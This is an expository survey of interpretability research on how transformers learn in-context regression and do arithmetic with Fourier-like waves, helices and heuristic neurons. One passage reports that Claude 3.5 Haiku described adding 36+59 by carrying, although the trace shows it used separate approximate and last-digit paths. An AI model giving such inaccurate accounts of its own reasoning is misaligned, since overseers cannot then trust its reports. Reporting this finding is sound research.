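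Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one attention layer can carry out one of these steps if it omits the softmax, the function that normally turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1. After one step from zero, with N examples and step size η, the prediction for a new input x is

(η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x).

The layer can use xᵢ · x as the attention score for example i and yᵢ as the information it passes on. In the example, the scores are 3 and 6, so the sum is 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30. Multiplying by 0.2/2 gives 3, as before. The same layer can replace the values 2 and 4 with the remaining errors, 1 and 2, which a second layer can use to take the next step.

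This shows only that a transformer could work this way. To test whether training produces this method, von Oswald and colleagues trained single layers on random problems with ten inputs and ten examples. The layers' predictions matched one step of gradient descent almost perfectly, and after a simple rescaling their weights matched those the researchers had worked out by hand. Averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. On inputs larger than those in training, the layers got worse in the same way as gradient descent does. A method that merely agreed with gradient descent on the training problems would probably have failed at least one of these tests.

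The match is looser for deeper networks. Trained networks with two or five layers did better than the same number of gradient descent steps. Von Oswald and colleagues matched the networks with a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step to correct for the curvature of the error. For the five-layer network, they had to tune ten numbers, a step size and a correction for each layer. Averaging the network's weights with the handmade ones now raised the loss. The match was also worse when the researchers restored the softmax and other standard parts. They expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

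Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, mainly compared the answers of ordinary transformers with those of textbook methods. With eight input variables and no noise, a 16-layer transformer agreed closely with least squares. With fewer than eight examples, many rules fitted the examples perfectly, and the transformer's answers matched the rule with the smallest weights, which is the one least squares conventionally gives.

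When Akyürek and colleagues added noise to the examples, the transformer switched to ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ for large weights. In the example, ridge regression gives w = 10/(5 + λ), so a penalty of 1 lowers w from 2 to 1.67. The best penalty is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the true weights. Of the penalties they tried, this one fitted the transformer best at every noise level.

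Egan's ecological component has a larger role in explaining ridge regression than it had for modular addition. The best penalty depends on how noisy the examples are and how large the true weights tend to be. These facts about the network's problems explain why one version of ridge regression counts as success and another does not. The experimenters still chose these conditions, as they chose the addition table.

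It is easier to establish which function a transformer computes than which algorithm it uses. Transformers with eight or more layers came closest to least squares, those with two to four layers to ridge regression, and those with one layer to a single step of gradient descent, though that last match was not very close. Gradient descent that starts from zero and runs for long enough also arrives at the least-squares answer with the smallest weights, so matching least squares cannot show whether a deep transformer uses gradient descent.

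Akyürek and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to look for intermediate results in the transformer's activity. The sums of the products xy became readable around layer 7 and the weights w around layer 12, the order expected from either method. But the probes had to be non-linear to read these results well, and probing alone doesn't show that the transformer uses these results.

*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) disputes the gradient descent account and argues that trained transformers use a second-order method, one that takes the curvature of the error into account. In the example, gradient descent halves the remaining error at each step, so one sixteenth of it is left after four steps. Second-order methods can roughly square the remaining fraction at each step, so one half after the first step would fall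 to a quarter, a sixteenth and then 1/256 after the fourth. The difference matters because a transformer has a limited number of layers. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024) points out that when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, gradient descent needs correspondingly more steps, and so more layers.

The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. Both sides accept that a single linear attention layer can do gradient descent, and the 2023 paper cites a proof that no other weights for such a layer do better. For deeper networks, von Oswald and colleagues had already found that plain gradient descent was too slow, and their GD++ includes a correction for curvature. The two sides still disagree about which iterative method best describes a deep transformer, and a method with enough adjustable numbers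 can be made to fit many such networks.

### Programs extracted automatically

All these discoveries began with a researcher who had a function in mind. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried to automate the process with MIPS, a system that trains a network on a task and then tries to turn it into a short Python program. MIPS produced correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks on lists of numbers, one of the few available figures for how often such a search succeeds.

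MIPS uses recurrent networks. These keep a short vector of numbers, called the hidden state, and update it after each item in the list. MIPS searches for the smallest network that gets the task right, then records its hidden states and checks whether they fall into clusters or onto a regular grid. Clusters can represent combinations of bits, and grid points can represent whole numbers. MIPS can then write the network as a table of bits or whole numbers and search for the shortest formula that produces it.

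The system rediscovered the usual way of adding two binary numbers. Its program keeps one bit for the current digit and one for the carry, and updates both at each position. Michaud and colleagues used separate software to prove that the program correctly adds binary numbers of any length.

In the network that sums the last five numbers, the function became recognizable only after simplification. The program that MIPS first extracted keeps five variables, with starting values such as 198 and 483, and updates them with formulas that have no obvious meaning. It always gives the right answer, but so does the much clearer program that MIPS produced after rewriting the network's hidden state in different coordinates, which stores the last five numbers and adds them. MIPS also has to choose how to label clusters that stand for bits. It tries every labelling, of which there are 40,320 for eight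 clusters, and keeps the one that gives the shortest program.

The figure of 32 out of 62 is hard to generalize from. Michaud and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves, chose ones that a recurrent network should be able to solve, and discarded those that their networks failed to learn. The solved tasks are also mostly simple. Seven repeat an item from the input list, and another seven add up some or all of the items. For running totals modulo 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, MIPS found a program only for modulo 3, possibly because it looks for grids and bits, whereas networks that do modular addition often place the remainders on a circle.

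A network may have a recognizable function even when MIPS fails to extract it. Some networks gave nearly clean tables, but a few wrong entries kept the search from finding a formula, even though a person could see the pattern. Others, such as those that found the most common number in a list, apparently stored continuous quantities, which MIPS wasn't designed to handle.

Three of the solved tasks were about Newtonian motion, including one named after Newton's law of gravity. In that task, gravity is constant, as it roughly is near the ground, and doesn't depend on the distance between two bodies. At each step, the network receives a push, subtracts 1 for gravity, adds the result to the velocity, and adds the velocity to the position, so it only has to keep two running totals.

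### Orbits without Newton's law

In all the successful cases, researchers knew an exact solution before they looked, could generate or list all the data they needed, and worked with a small network. Because they knew the solution, they knew what to search for, and the small network gave them fewer places to search. With the data, they could calculate what each internal quantity should be for each input. Shai and colleagues expect this calculation to become impractical for natural language.

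Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, also studied a problem with an exact solution and unlimited data, but used a larger network. They simulated planets orbiting a sun under Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences of positions, each from a different solar system. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variance in positions in new solar systems.

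Kepler could also predict orbits very well, using ellipses and other geometric patterns, before Newton explained them by a force. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the transformer was more like Kepler or Newton. They trained it further on small amounts of data for new tasks and observed how it generalized, without examining its weights. They reasoned that a network organized around Newton's mechanics should easily learn other quantities that follow from it.

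One of these tasks was to predict the force on a planet. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. After further training on 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, the transformer predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then trained it on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same procedure recovered the correct law every time from a comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and positions.

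This is good evidence that the transformer did not base its predictions on Newton's force law in a way that carried over to new tasks. But the test may have been harder for the transformer than for the comparison model. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, which the comparison model received directly. The transformer received a sequence of positions, which contains very little information about that mass because a light planet's path is almost independent of it. This would not explain all of the failure, because the transformer also did badly on a broader set of tasks based on the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities.

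Vafa and colleagues took networks trained on the board game Othello and trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. On new tasks, the networks also tended to treat different boards alike if the boards had the same legal moves. In Shai and colleagues' XOR result, by contrast, the transformer kept apart states with the same odds for the next symbol. These results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. A linear map can find a distinction in a network's activity even if that distinction has little influence on what the network learns next.

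The task also did not strictly require the force law, since a network can work out a planet's orbit from successive positions and continue it without calculating a force. By contrast, predicting the XOR process as well as possible requires the information in the belief states. Vafa and colleagues report that an earlier study did recover Newton's law of gravity from a network trained on orbits, but that network had Newton's laws of motion built into it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, describes the reason for the transformer's failure as unclear and investigates how built-in assumptions affect what such networks learn.

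Vafa and colleagues did not look inside the transformer, so their results do not show which function it uses to predict the orbits so accurately. They interpret its behaviour as a collection of rules of thumb, each suited to particular data. The transformer could also contain a version of Kepler's geometry, which would be a known function too, but finding it would require inspecting the network as Nanda and colleagues inspected a far smaller one.

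## Do large language models do arithmetic with known functions?

Large language models learn to add as a by-product of learning to predict text, rather than by completing an addition table. GPT-2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a single token for every whole number up to 520. To add 15 and 93, it looks up a vector for each number, as Nanda and colleagues' network did, and must then give the token "108" the highest score. Ordinary addition, unlike modular addition, never wraps around, so there is no obvious reason for waves to help.

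### Rough size and exact remainders

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.74 per cent of new questions correctly. They worked out what it would have answered if it had stopped after each of its 48 layers. Between layers 20 and 30, the answer was rarely right but often within 10 of the right one.

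Some layers raised the scores of all numbers near 108, which determined the approximate size of the answer. Others raised the scores of all numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a number such as 2 or 10. For example, feed-forward layer 33 raised the scores of even numbers, and layer 45 raised the scores of numbers ending in 8.

A discrete Fourier transform of these scores showed the same division. It found some long waves and strong short ones with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, where the period is the number of steps in one cycle. A wave of period 10 that peaks at 108 also peaks at 98, 118 and every other number ending in 8. The five strongest waves in the final scores were enough to pick out 108.

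Zhou and colleagues then filtered out the long waves (periods above about 10) or the short ones and measured accuracy on the test questions.

| Waves removed | From attention layers | From feed-forward layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without the long waves in its feed-forward layers, the model gave answers that were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. Without the short waves in its attention layers, its answers were off by less than 6.

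The short waves come from the original training on general text. When the researchers trained a model of the same design on sums alone, starting from random weights, it reached only 94.44 per cent accuracy, showed no strong short waves and was often off by one. GPT-2-small, a smaller model, reached 53.95 per cent accuracy from random weights, but 100 per cent in all five runs when the researchers gave it the number vectors of a pre-trained model and kept them fixed.

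Zhou and colleagues also found the short waves in GPT-J and Phi-2, which they prompted with examples instead of training further. For GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2 they could study only the answers. Every error by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was a multiple of 10, as were 87 per cent of PaLM-2's. They take this as a sign of the same mechanism, but the evidence is weak, because forgetting to carry also gives an answer that is off by 10.

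### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models without any further training. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J was right 80.5 per cent of the time, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B 98 per cent. The researchers proposed that each model's vector for a number a is a weighted combination of nine functions of a:

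a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

With a single period T, the points lie on a helix, like a coiled spring. A point's position around the coil gives the number's remainder when divided by T, and its height gives the number's size. The full version has four coils that share one upward direction.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced that number's vector with the right number's vector, or an approximation of it, and measured how much the score of the correct answer rose. The table gives the rise for each replacement at the layer where it worked best.

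| Replacement vector | Rise in the correct answer's score |
|---|---|
| The true vector | 8.34 |
| Helix, nine functions | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the upward line | 6.83 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial in a, nine terms | 3.09 |

Principal components are the directions along which the vectors vary most, so no other nine directions can explain more of the variance. The helix still contributed more to the answer. Variance explained can therefore mislead in a language model, although it was a useful measure for the small modular network. A number's vector carries much that is unrelated to addition, and a formula can leave that out without making the addition worse.

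A helix fitted to 80 per cent of the numbers also worked on the other 20 per cent, while one fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. Removing the helix's directions from the vector did about as much damage as removing the whole vector.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the sum through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into scores for the possible answers. When the researchers held all but about 1 per cent of the neurons at their average values, the model got 80 per cent of the sums right. They fitted the inputs of these remaining neurons with waves in a, b and a + b. When they replaced the real inputs with the fitted waves, the model kept roughly three quarters of that performance.

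Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock algorithm. They have good evidence for the start and end of the process, but they acknowledge that they did not find where the models multiply sines and cosines. A network using the pizza algorithm would also begin with circles for a and b and end with a circle for a + b, so their conclusion about the middle step is a guess. The helix for a + b also had less effect on the answer in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models, and they think Llama probably uses a modified method.

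### 36 + 59 in waves

The sum 36 + 59 shows how waves of these periods can narrow down an answer. On the circle of period 10, 36 is six tenths of a turn and 59 is nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, the position of numbers that end in 5. On the circle of period 5 they make exactly one turn, so the answer is a multiple of 5, and on the circle of period 2 they make half a turn, so the answer is odd. The circle of period 100 puts the answer at 95 hundredths of a turn, but a wave this long hardly distinguishes 95 from 94 or 96.

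Suppose that each possible answer c receives the clock's score, cos(2π(a + b − c)/T), from each circle, with equal weights:

| Answer | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **95** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **4** |
| 94 or 96 | −1 | 0.309 | 0.809 | 0.998 | 1.116 |
| 93 or 97 | 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 0.992 | 1.492 |
| 90 or 100 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.951 | −0.049 |
| 85 or 105 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.809 | 3.809 |

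The neighbouring numbers score much lower, and the likeliest wrong answers are 85 and 105. A model that adds this way should therefore make errors of 10, as GPT-J does. Among its wrong answers that were numbers, 45.7 per cent were 10 too low and 27.9 per cent were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether failures to carry could explain these errors. If they did, answers that were 10 too low should be more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but they were not. The final scores showed a strong wave of period 10. They also showed a slight general preference for smaller numbers, which would explain why more answers were too low than too high.

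All four waves also give identical scores to numbers 100 apart, such as 95 and 195, so only the helix's linear component, a, can separate them.

A model that only added along that direction would make many mistakes. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number vectors with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.997. Adding positions along the line still gave the right answer for fewer than 20 per cent of sums up to 100, while GPT-J got more than 80 per cent right. A small error in position on the line is enough to turn 95 into 96, whereas the short waves put those numbers far apart.

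### A bag of heuristics

Four months before the helix paper, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) described some of the same models quite differently. It examined individual neurons in Llama-3 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In Llama-3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers, or 1.5 per cent of the neurons in those layers, were enough for nearly all of the model's performance on problems it answered correctly.

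Many of these neurons responded to a pattern that a person can name. For 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others are active when the first number is even, or when an operand falls in a certain interval. Each adds a little to the score of 158. Nikankin and colleagues called these rules heuristics and wrote a program to sort neurons by type of rule. The program counted a neuron as following a rule if the problems that activated it overlapped with those the rule covers, using a threshold of 0.6. By that test, 91 per cent of the top neurons followed at least one rule.

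Switching off all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the problems covered by their rule by an average of 29 per cent, from a baseline of 95 per cent, and reduced it less on other problems. Switching off the neurons whose rules matched a particular problem lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. In copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage from step 23,000 on. There was no sign that the model had used a different method earlier in training.

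Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized answers. They regard the waves that Zhou and colleagues found as only a partial view. They also acknowledge a risk in their own method, since people defined the rules before the program searched for them.

The catalogue of rules predicts which problems the model will do worse on when certain neurons are removed, but it is less useful for explaining why the intact model fails. Problems that Llama-3-8B got wrong had, on average, slightly more matching neurons than those it got right, but those neurons supported the right answer less strongly. The wave account explains errors better, at least for addition in GPT-J, because it predicts which wrong answers will appear.

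Several of the rules are waves. A neuron that is active for even results and inactive for odd ones follows a wave of period 2. The rule "the result ends in 5" repeats every ten numbers, so the Fourier transform breaks it into a constant plus waves of periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. Zhou and colleagues found four of these five waves in GPT-2-XL. A rule about a range is instead a single broad bump, and the nearest equivalent is a long wave that peaks around the answer.

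### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the same kind of sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The method, described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), replaces the model's feed-forward layers with a substitute made of 30 million "features". Few features are active at a time, so people can often tell what each one responds to. Researchers then trace which features influenced which others on one input. Because the trace describes the substitute, they test it by suppressing or exchanging features in the original model.

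For 36 + 59, the trace splits into two paths:

- The rough path begins with features for adding something near 57. They feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which in turn feeds one for a sum near 92.
- The exact path uses only the last digits. Features for adding a number that ends in 9 feed a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and this leads to a feature for sums that end in 5.

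The two results combine to give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Because numbers that end in 5 are 10 apart, the rough path can be wrong by nearly 5 without changing the answer. This also explains why the trace contains no step for carrying. A pupil who adds 6 and 9 has to carry a 1 into the tens column, but here the rough sum already includes the extra ten.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. People add this way, but the trace shows that the model used a different method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain sums from explanations in its training text, and learned to do them by a separate process.

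The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like a sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature is active just before the year. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. This is the most convincing of their tests because the swap produced the one predicted result in a context they had not chosen for its arithmetic.

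The feature for 6 and 9 seems to be an entry in a memorized table of one-digit sums, as Lindsey and colleagues describe it. A table and a rotation can both compute addition modulo 10, but by different procedures. The tracing method may favour the table because it is trained to keep few features active. A feature that responds only to a 6 and a 9 is active for 2 of the 100 pairs of last digits, while a wave is active for nearly all of them. Researchers tracing a model that adds last digits by rotation might therefore still find something like a table. A table can also look like a rotation, because a Fourier transform will find waves of period 10 in its output.

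### Months, weekdays and hours

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, May 2026) is the closest look so far at how the neurons and the waves fit together. It tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and similar ones about weekdays and hours. Such questions ought to be the best place in a language model to find the modular addition of the small networks. Earlier researchers had shown that the model's vectors for the months lie on a circle, so the natural guess is that the model adds six months by rotating six places around it.

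When asked which month comes six months after August, Llama first computes 6 + 8 = 14, as August is the eighth month, and only later converts 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by moving activity between questions. When they inserted the layer 18 activity from the August question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14. In over 60 per cent of cases, the model gave either the expected number or one exactly 100 higher, such as 114, and it never answered with a month. Inserting activity from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer February.

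When Llama gave the wrong month for a question such as twenty months after October, the transferred activity still produced the right sum, in this case 30, 63 per cent of the time. The model had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month. The circle for the answer became readable at the last position only in layers 22 to 25, after the sum was complete. Llama did represent the months on a circle, which corresponds to a known function, but it did not use that circle to add.

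The adding happens largely in 28 neurons of layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's neurons. When Feucht and colleagues set these neurons to zero, accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95 to 24 per cent. When they set all the other neurons in the layer to zero, it fell only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons form groups by period (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100). Each neuron responds periodically to the sum and pushes the running vector in a direction on the circle of the same period. Within each group, the pushes add up to a vector that points to the sum's position on that circle. For 18 + 4, the period-5 group points to the position for 2, because 22 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

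One pair of neurons fits both descriptions. The first is active when one number is even and the other is odd, and the second when both are even. Nikankin and colleagues would call these parity heuristics, and together they make up the wave of period 2. Setting only these two neurons to zero moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours. In the table for 36 + 59, removing the column for T = 2 would shrink the lead of 95 over 94 and 96 from about 2.9 to about 0.9, which may explain this shift.

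Adding the periods 20 and 50 changes that calculation. With all six waves at equal weight, 95 would score 6 and its closest rivals about 3.5, apart from numbers exactly 100 away, so errors of 10 would no longer stand out as the most likely mistake. This may partly explain why Llama-3.1-8B adds more accurately than GPT-J, though the real weights are not equal and GPT-J may have such waves too.

Llama's feed-forward layers also suit the clock algorithm better than GPT-J's because they contain a gate, which multiplies two quantities computed from the input. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, 17 of the 28 neurons had one quantity that depended on the first number and another that depended on the second, as the trigonometric identities require. But for ordinary sums, both quantities depended on both numbers, so the model does not follow the textbook identities neatly there either.

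Feucht and colleagues studied one model. To steer its answers, they had to make their artificial waves ten times stronger than the natural ones, which suggests that other parts of the model also affect the result. They suspect that their selection missed neurons with longer periods, because most of the remaining errors came from sums of two large numbers.

### One method or several?

For sums of two numbers below 100, the accounts mostly describe the same computation at different levels of detail. Zhou and colleagues' long and short waves correspond to the rough and exact paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, respectively. The neurons that Nikankin and colleagues sorted by range and by remainder make up such paths. Feucht and colleagues grouped the most important neurons in Llama-3.1-8B into waves.

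Some of the claims do conflict. Nikankin and colleagues described the rules as unrelated to one another, but the neurons in Llama's layer 18 are organized into groups that each work out one remainder or position. The evidence does not fully support the claim that these models add with the clock algorithm, because nobody in these studies isolated the trigonometric step for ordinary addition. Researchers also disagree about where the exact part is computed. Zhou and colleagues located it mainly in attention layers, while the others located it in feed-forward layers. They used different models, and Zhou and colleagues had trained theirs further. Kantamneni and Tegmark's results also suggest a way to reconcile these findings, since a few late attention heads in GPT-J pass on a sum that feed-forward layers have already computed.

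The method combines addition modulo 2, 5 and 10 with rounding before adding, all of which are known functions. Each function adds to the scores of the possible answers, and the model gives the answer with the highest total. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, except that a rough size replaces some of the remainders. Researchers can use this description to predict errors, such as GPT-J's errors of 10. But the method is not a single function like the small network's sum of five waves, because the rough size and the remainders fail separately and can come from different layers.

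Language models repeatedly learn periods of 2, 5 and 10, which are divisors of ten, presumably because people write numbers in base ten. This explanation rests on a fact about the models' training text, the kind of fact that Egan's ecological component requires. The small networks' frequencies had no such explanation because they depended on random starting weights.

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds Fourier structure in the number vectors of language models generally, but a simple linear rule can sort the vectors only under particular choices of training data, design, tokenizer and training method. So a peak at period 10 in the Fourier transform does not guarantee that a later layer can easily read the last digit. In models that learned only addition, the tokenizer was decisive. If numbers are split into three-digit tokens, the model must produce the sum modulo 1,000 (for 734 + 589 = 1,323,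 the token 323), and circles emerge. If each number has one token, several methods work, and which one appears depends on the training method and on chance. Zhou and colleagues' models without short waves, which also learned only addition and had one token per number, are consistent with this.

Outside addition and subtraction of small numbers, the heuristic account is better supported. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix did worse than principal components on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so the models must use something about numbers that the helix omits. Longer sums need other mechanisms. *Close enough?* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in some models that store a three-digit number as one token. It also reports that Wen and colleagues traced errors in ten-digit sums to noise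 in an internal signal for the carry, which typically leaves a digit off by one. The two paths for 36 + 59 do not use a carry. Nikankin and colleagues also expect that models which read one digit at a time may work differently from those they studied.

All of these detailed traces come from models released in 2024 or earlier, including Llama-3.1-8B, which was studied in 2026. They show how moderately capable models add small numbers in a single pass. The strongest models of 2026 may do it differently.

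### Counting characters to the end of a line

Claude 3.5 Haiku also does arithmetic on text that contains no arithmetic problem. In text with lines of fixed width, such as old emails or source code, a model has to predict where each line breaks. If a line may hold 20 characters and so far contains "The cat sat on the", it has used 18. A space and the word "mat" would need 4 more, so the next token should be a line break. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to keep a running total of token lengths and compare it with the line width.

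Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates how much room is left on a line of text. The model stores a running total of token lengths as a position along a curve in the space of its activity. Each feature in a group covers a stretch of the curve, so it is most active at a certain count and gives way to the next feature as the count rises. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, neurons that are active when an animal is at a particular spot. The model adds up token lengths to move along the curve, and attention heads then "twist" the curve, which lets the model estimate the remaining room.

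The function here is a running total, which is as familiar as addition modulo 10 and is the same function that Egan's eye-position network computes from pulses. But researchers had to discover the form in which the model stores the total, and no textbook formula had led them to expect it. A curve can separate nearby counts, such as 18 and 19, more widely than a straight line of limited length can, which is the same advantage that the short waves have in arithmetic. Placing the break correctly depends on distinguishing these counts.

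Not all other models have this ability. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on models with public weights, reports that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks. Its comparisons separate the effects of design and training data from those of scale.

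## How rare are recognizable functions in large models, and why?

To measure reliably how rare recognizable functions are, researchers would have to take a fair sample of what a large model does, try to explain each item, and count the failures as carefully as the successes. Nobody seems to have done this, so estimates have to rely on figures collected for other reasons.

"Rare" can also refer to how many of a model's behaviours depend on a known function, how much of its internal computation such functions account for, or how often researchers who look for one find it. The answers may differ widely for the same model. Llama-3.1-8B adds small numbers largely with 28 neurons whose activations follow waves. Addition is a useful behaviour, but those neurons are only about 0.006 per cent of the model's total. By contrast, 85 per cent of the hidden units in Nanda and colleagues' small network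 follow waves.

### What the published figures measure

Lindsey and colleagues estimated in 2025 that their tracing method gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku, though they found this hard to quantify precisely. This is the closest available estimate of the share of a model's behaviours that researchers can explain. The researchers chose the prompts, so we can infer little from the figure about the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

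Satisfying insight is also a looser standard than finding a known mathematical function. In one of their successes, the model completes the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This explains the answer well, but it describes the model looking up two facts in turn, rather than computing a function that mathematicians have already proved theorems about. The method therefore presumably revealed a known mathematical function for well under a quarter of those prompts.

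The same estimate is better evidence of how often attempts succeed, because it counts prompts that researchers tried to explain. The other available success rate is for automated program extraction, which worked on 32 of 62 tasks, but those were simple tasks in very small networks.

Estimates of how much of a model's internal computation has been captured come from sparse dictionaries. These are extra networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few entries from a very long list, in the hope that people can interpret each entry. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews tests that replaced a model's real activity with the dictionary's version. With a dictionary of 16 million entries, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computing power. GPT-2 small lost 10 per cent of its performance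 with a dictionary trained on text for one task, and 40 per cent with one trained on the full range of text.

These numbers measure how much of a model's performance remains after the rewriting, not how much of the model anyone understands. A dictionary could reproduce a layer perfectly and still have millions of entries that nobody could interpret. In a summary of its tracing work for general readers, Anthropic acknowledged that the method captures only a fraction of Claude's total computation, even on short, simple prompts. The figures also come from the tools and models of 2023 to 2025, and better tools could raise them.

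### Why small networks learn waves

Small networks trained on modular addition learn waves so often that several groups have tried to explain why. One reason is that every row of the addition table is a shifted copy of the others. Shifting a wave gives another wave of the same frequency, whereas shifting most other patterns changes how their frequencies combine.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, used this fact to derive the waves from the training data, whereas earlier theories began by writing the weights as waves. They showed that early in training, when the weights are small, the data affect learning mainly through these shifts. The Fourier waves are the patterns that keep their form under every shift, so each frequency in a hidden unit grows almost independently of the others. The derivation applies to an idealized network that learns from the complete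 table without errors.

A unit's random starting weights contain a little of each frequency, but competition between frequencies during training can leave it with only one. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 hidden units on the full addition table modulo 23. Each unit ended up with a single frequency, and together the units covered all 11. They proved that frequencies compete within each unit when the units square their input. The winner is the frequency with the best combination of a large starting size and input and output waves that start nearly aligned.

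A small head start is enough because growth speeds up as the weights grow. We can see this by simplifying Wang and colleagues' equations. Suppose that a unit's weights for *a*, for *b* and for the answers all have the same size x at some frequency, and that their waves are aligned. Then

dx/dt = Cx² − λx,

where C depends on the data and the learning rate, and λ is the strength of weight decay. With C = 1 and no weight decay, a frequency that starts at 0.10 reaches 1 at time 9 and 10 at time 9.9. A frequency that starts at 0.08 has reached only 0.29 and 0.38 at those times. The first was 25 per cent larger at the start and is 26 times larger by the end. Growth cannot really continue like this, since the equation holds only while the weights are small.

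Weight decay adds a threshold. If λ is 0.09, the right-hand side is positive for 0.10 and negative for 0.08, so the first frequency grows and the second shrinks towards zero. A unit whose frequencies all start below the threshold also shrinks towards zero.

Wang and colleagues also varied weight decay, which favors small weights, on a table in which a tenth of the training answers were random. Without weight decay, the network learned all the training answers, including the random ones, but got none of the unseen pairs right. At 0.0001, it learned the random answers and still got nearly all the unseen pairs right. At 0.0005, it generalized and forgot the random answers, and at 0.001 it failed to learn. Weight decay therefore helps only within a certain range.

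### A unit that doesn't settle

Competition between frequencies doesn't always leave just one. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, August 2026) shows that a single ReLU unit, trained alone on the whole addition table without weight decay, need not end up with one frequency, even if it responds to at least one input pair at the start. This had been an open question.

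The unit in the example responds only to the pair (0, 0), and its output weights lower the score of the right answer, 0. Training therefore reduces its response to that pair to zero, after which the unit outputs zero for every pair and its weights stop changing. Each of its three lists of weights has one value for the number 0 and another value for all the other numbers. A list in which one value differs from the rest, like 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, contains every frequency equally, so with modulus 113 each of the 56 frequencies has 1/56 of the total.

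Starting weights near those in the example lead to the same kind of result, so a unit with random starting weights has some chance of ending this way. In an appendix that Memana developed with the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, a unit can also stay active and memorize a single entry of the table.

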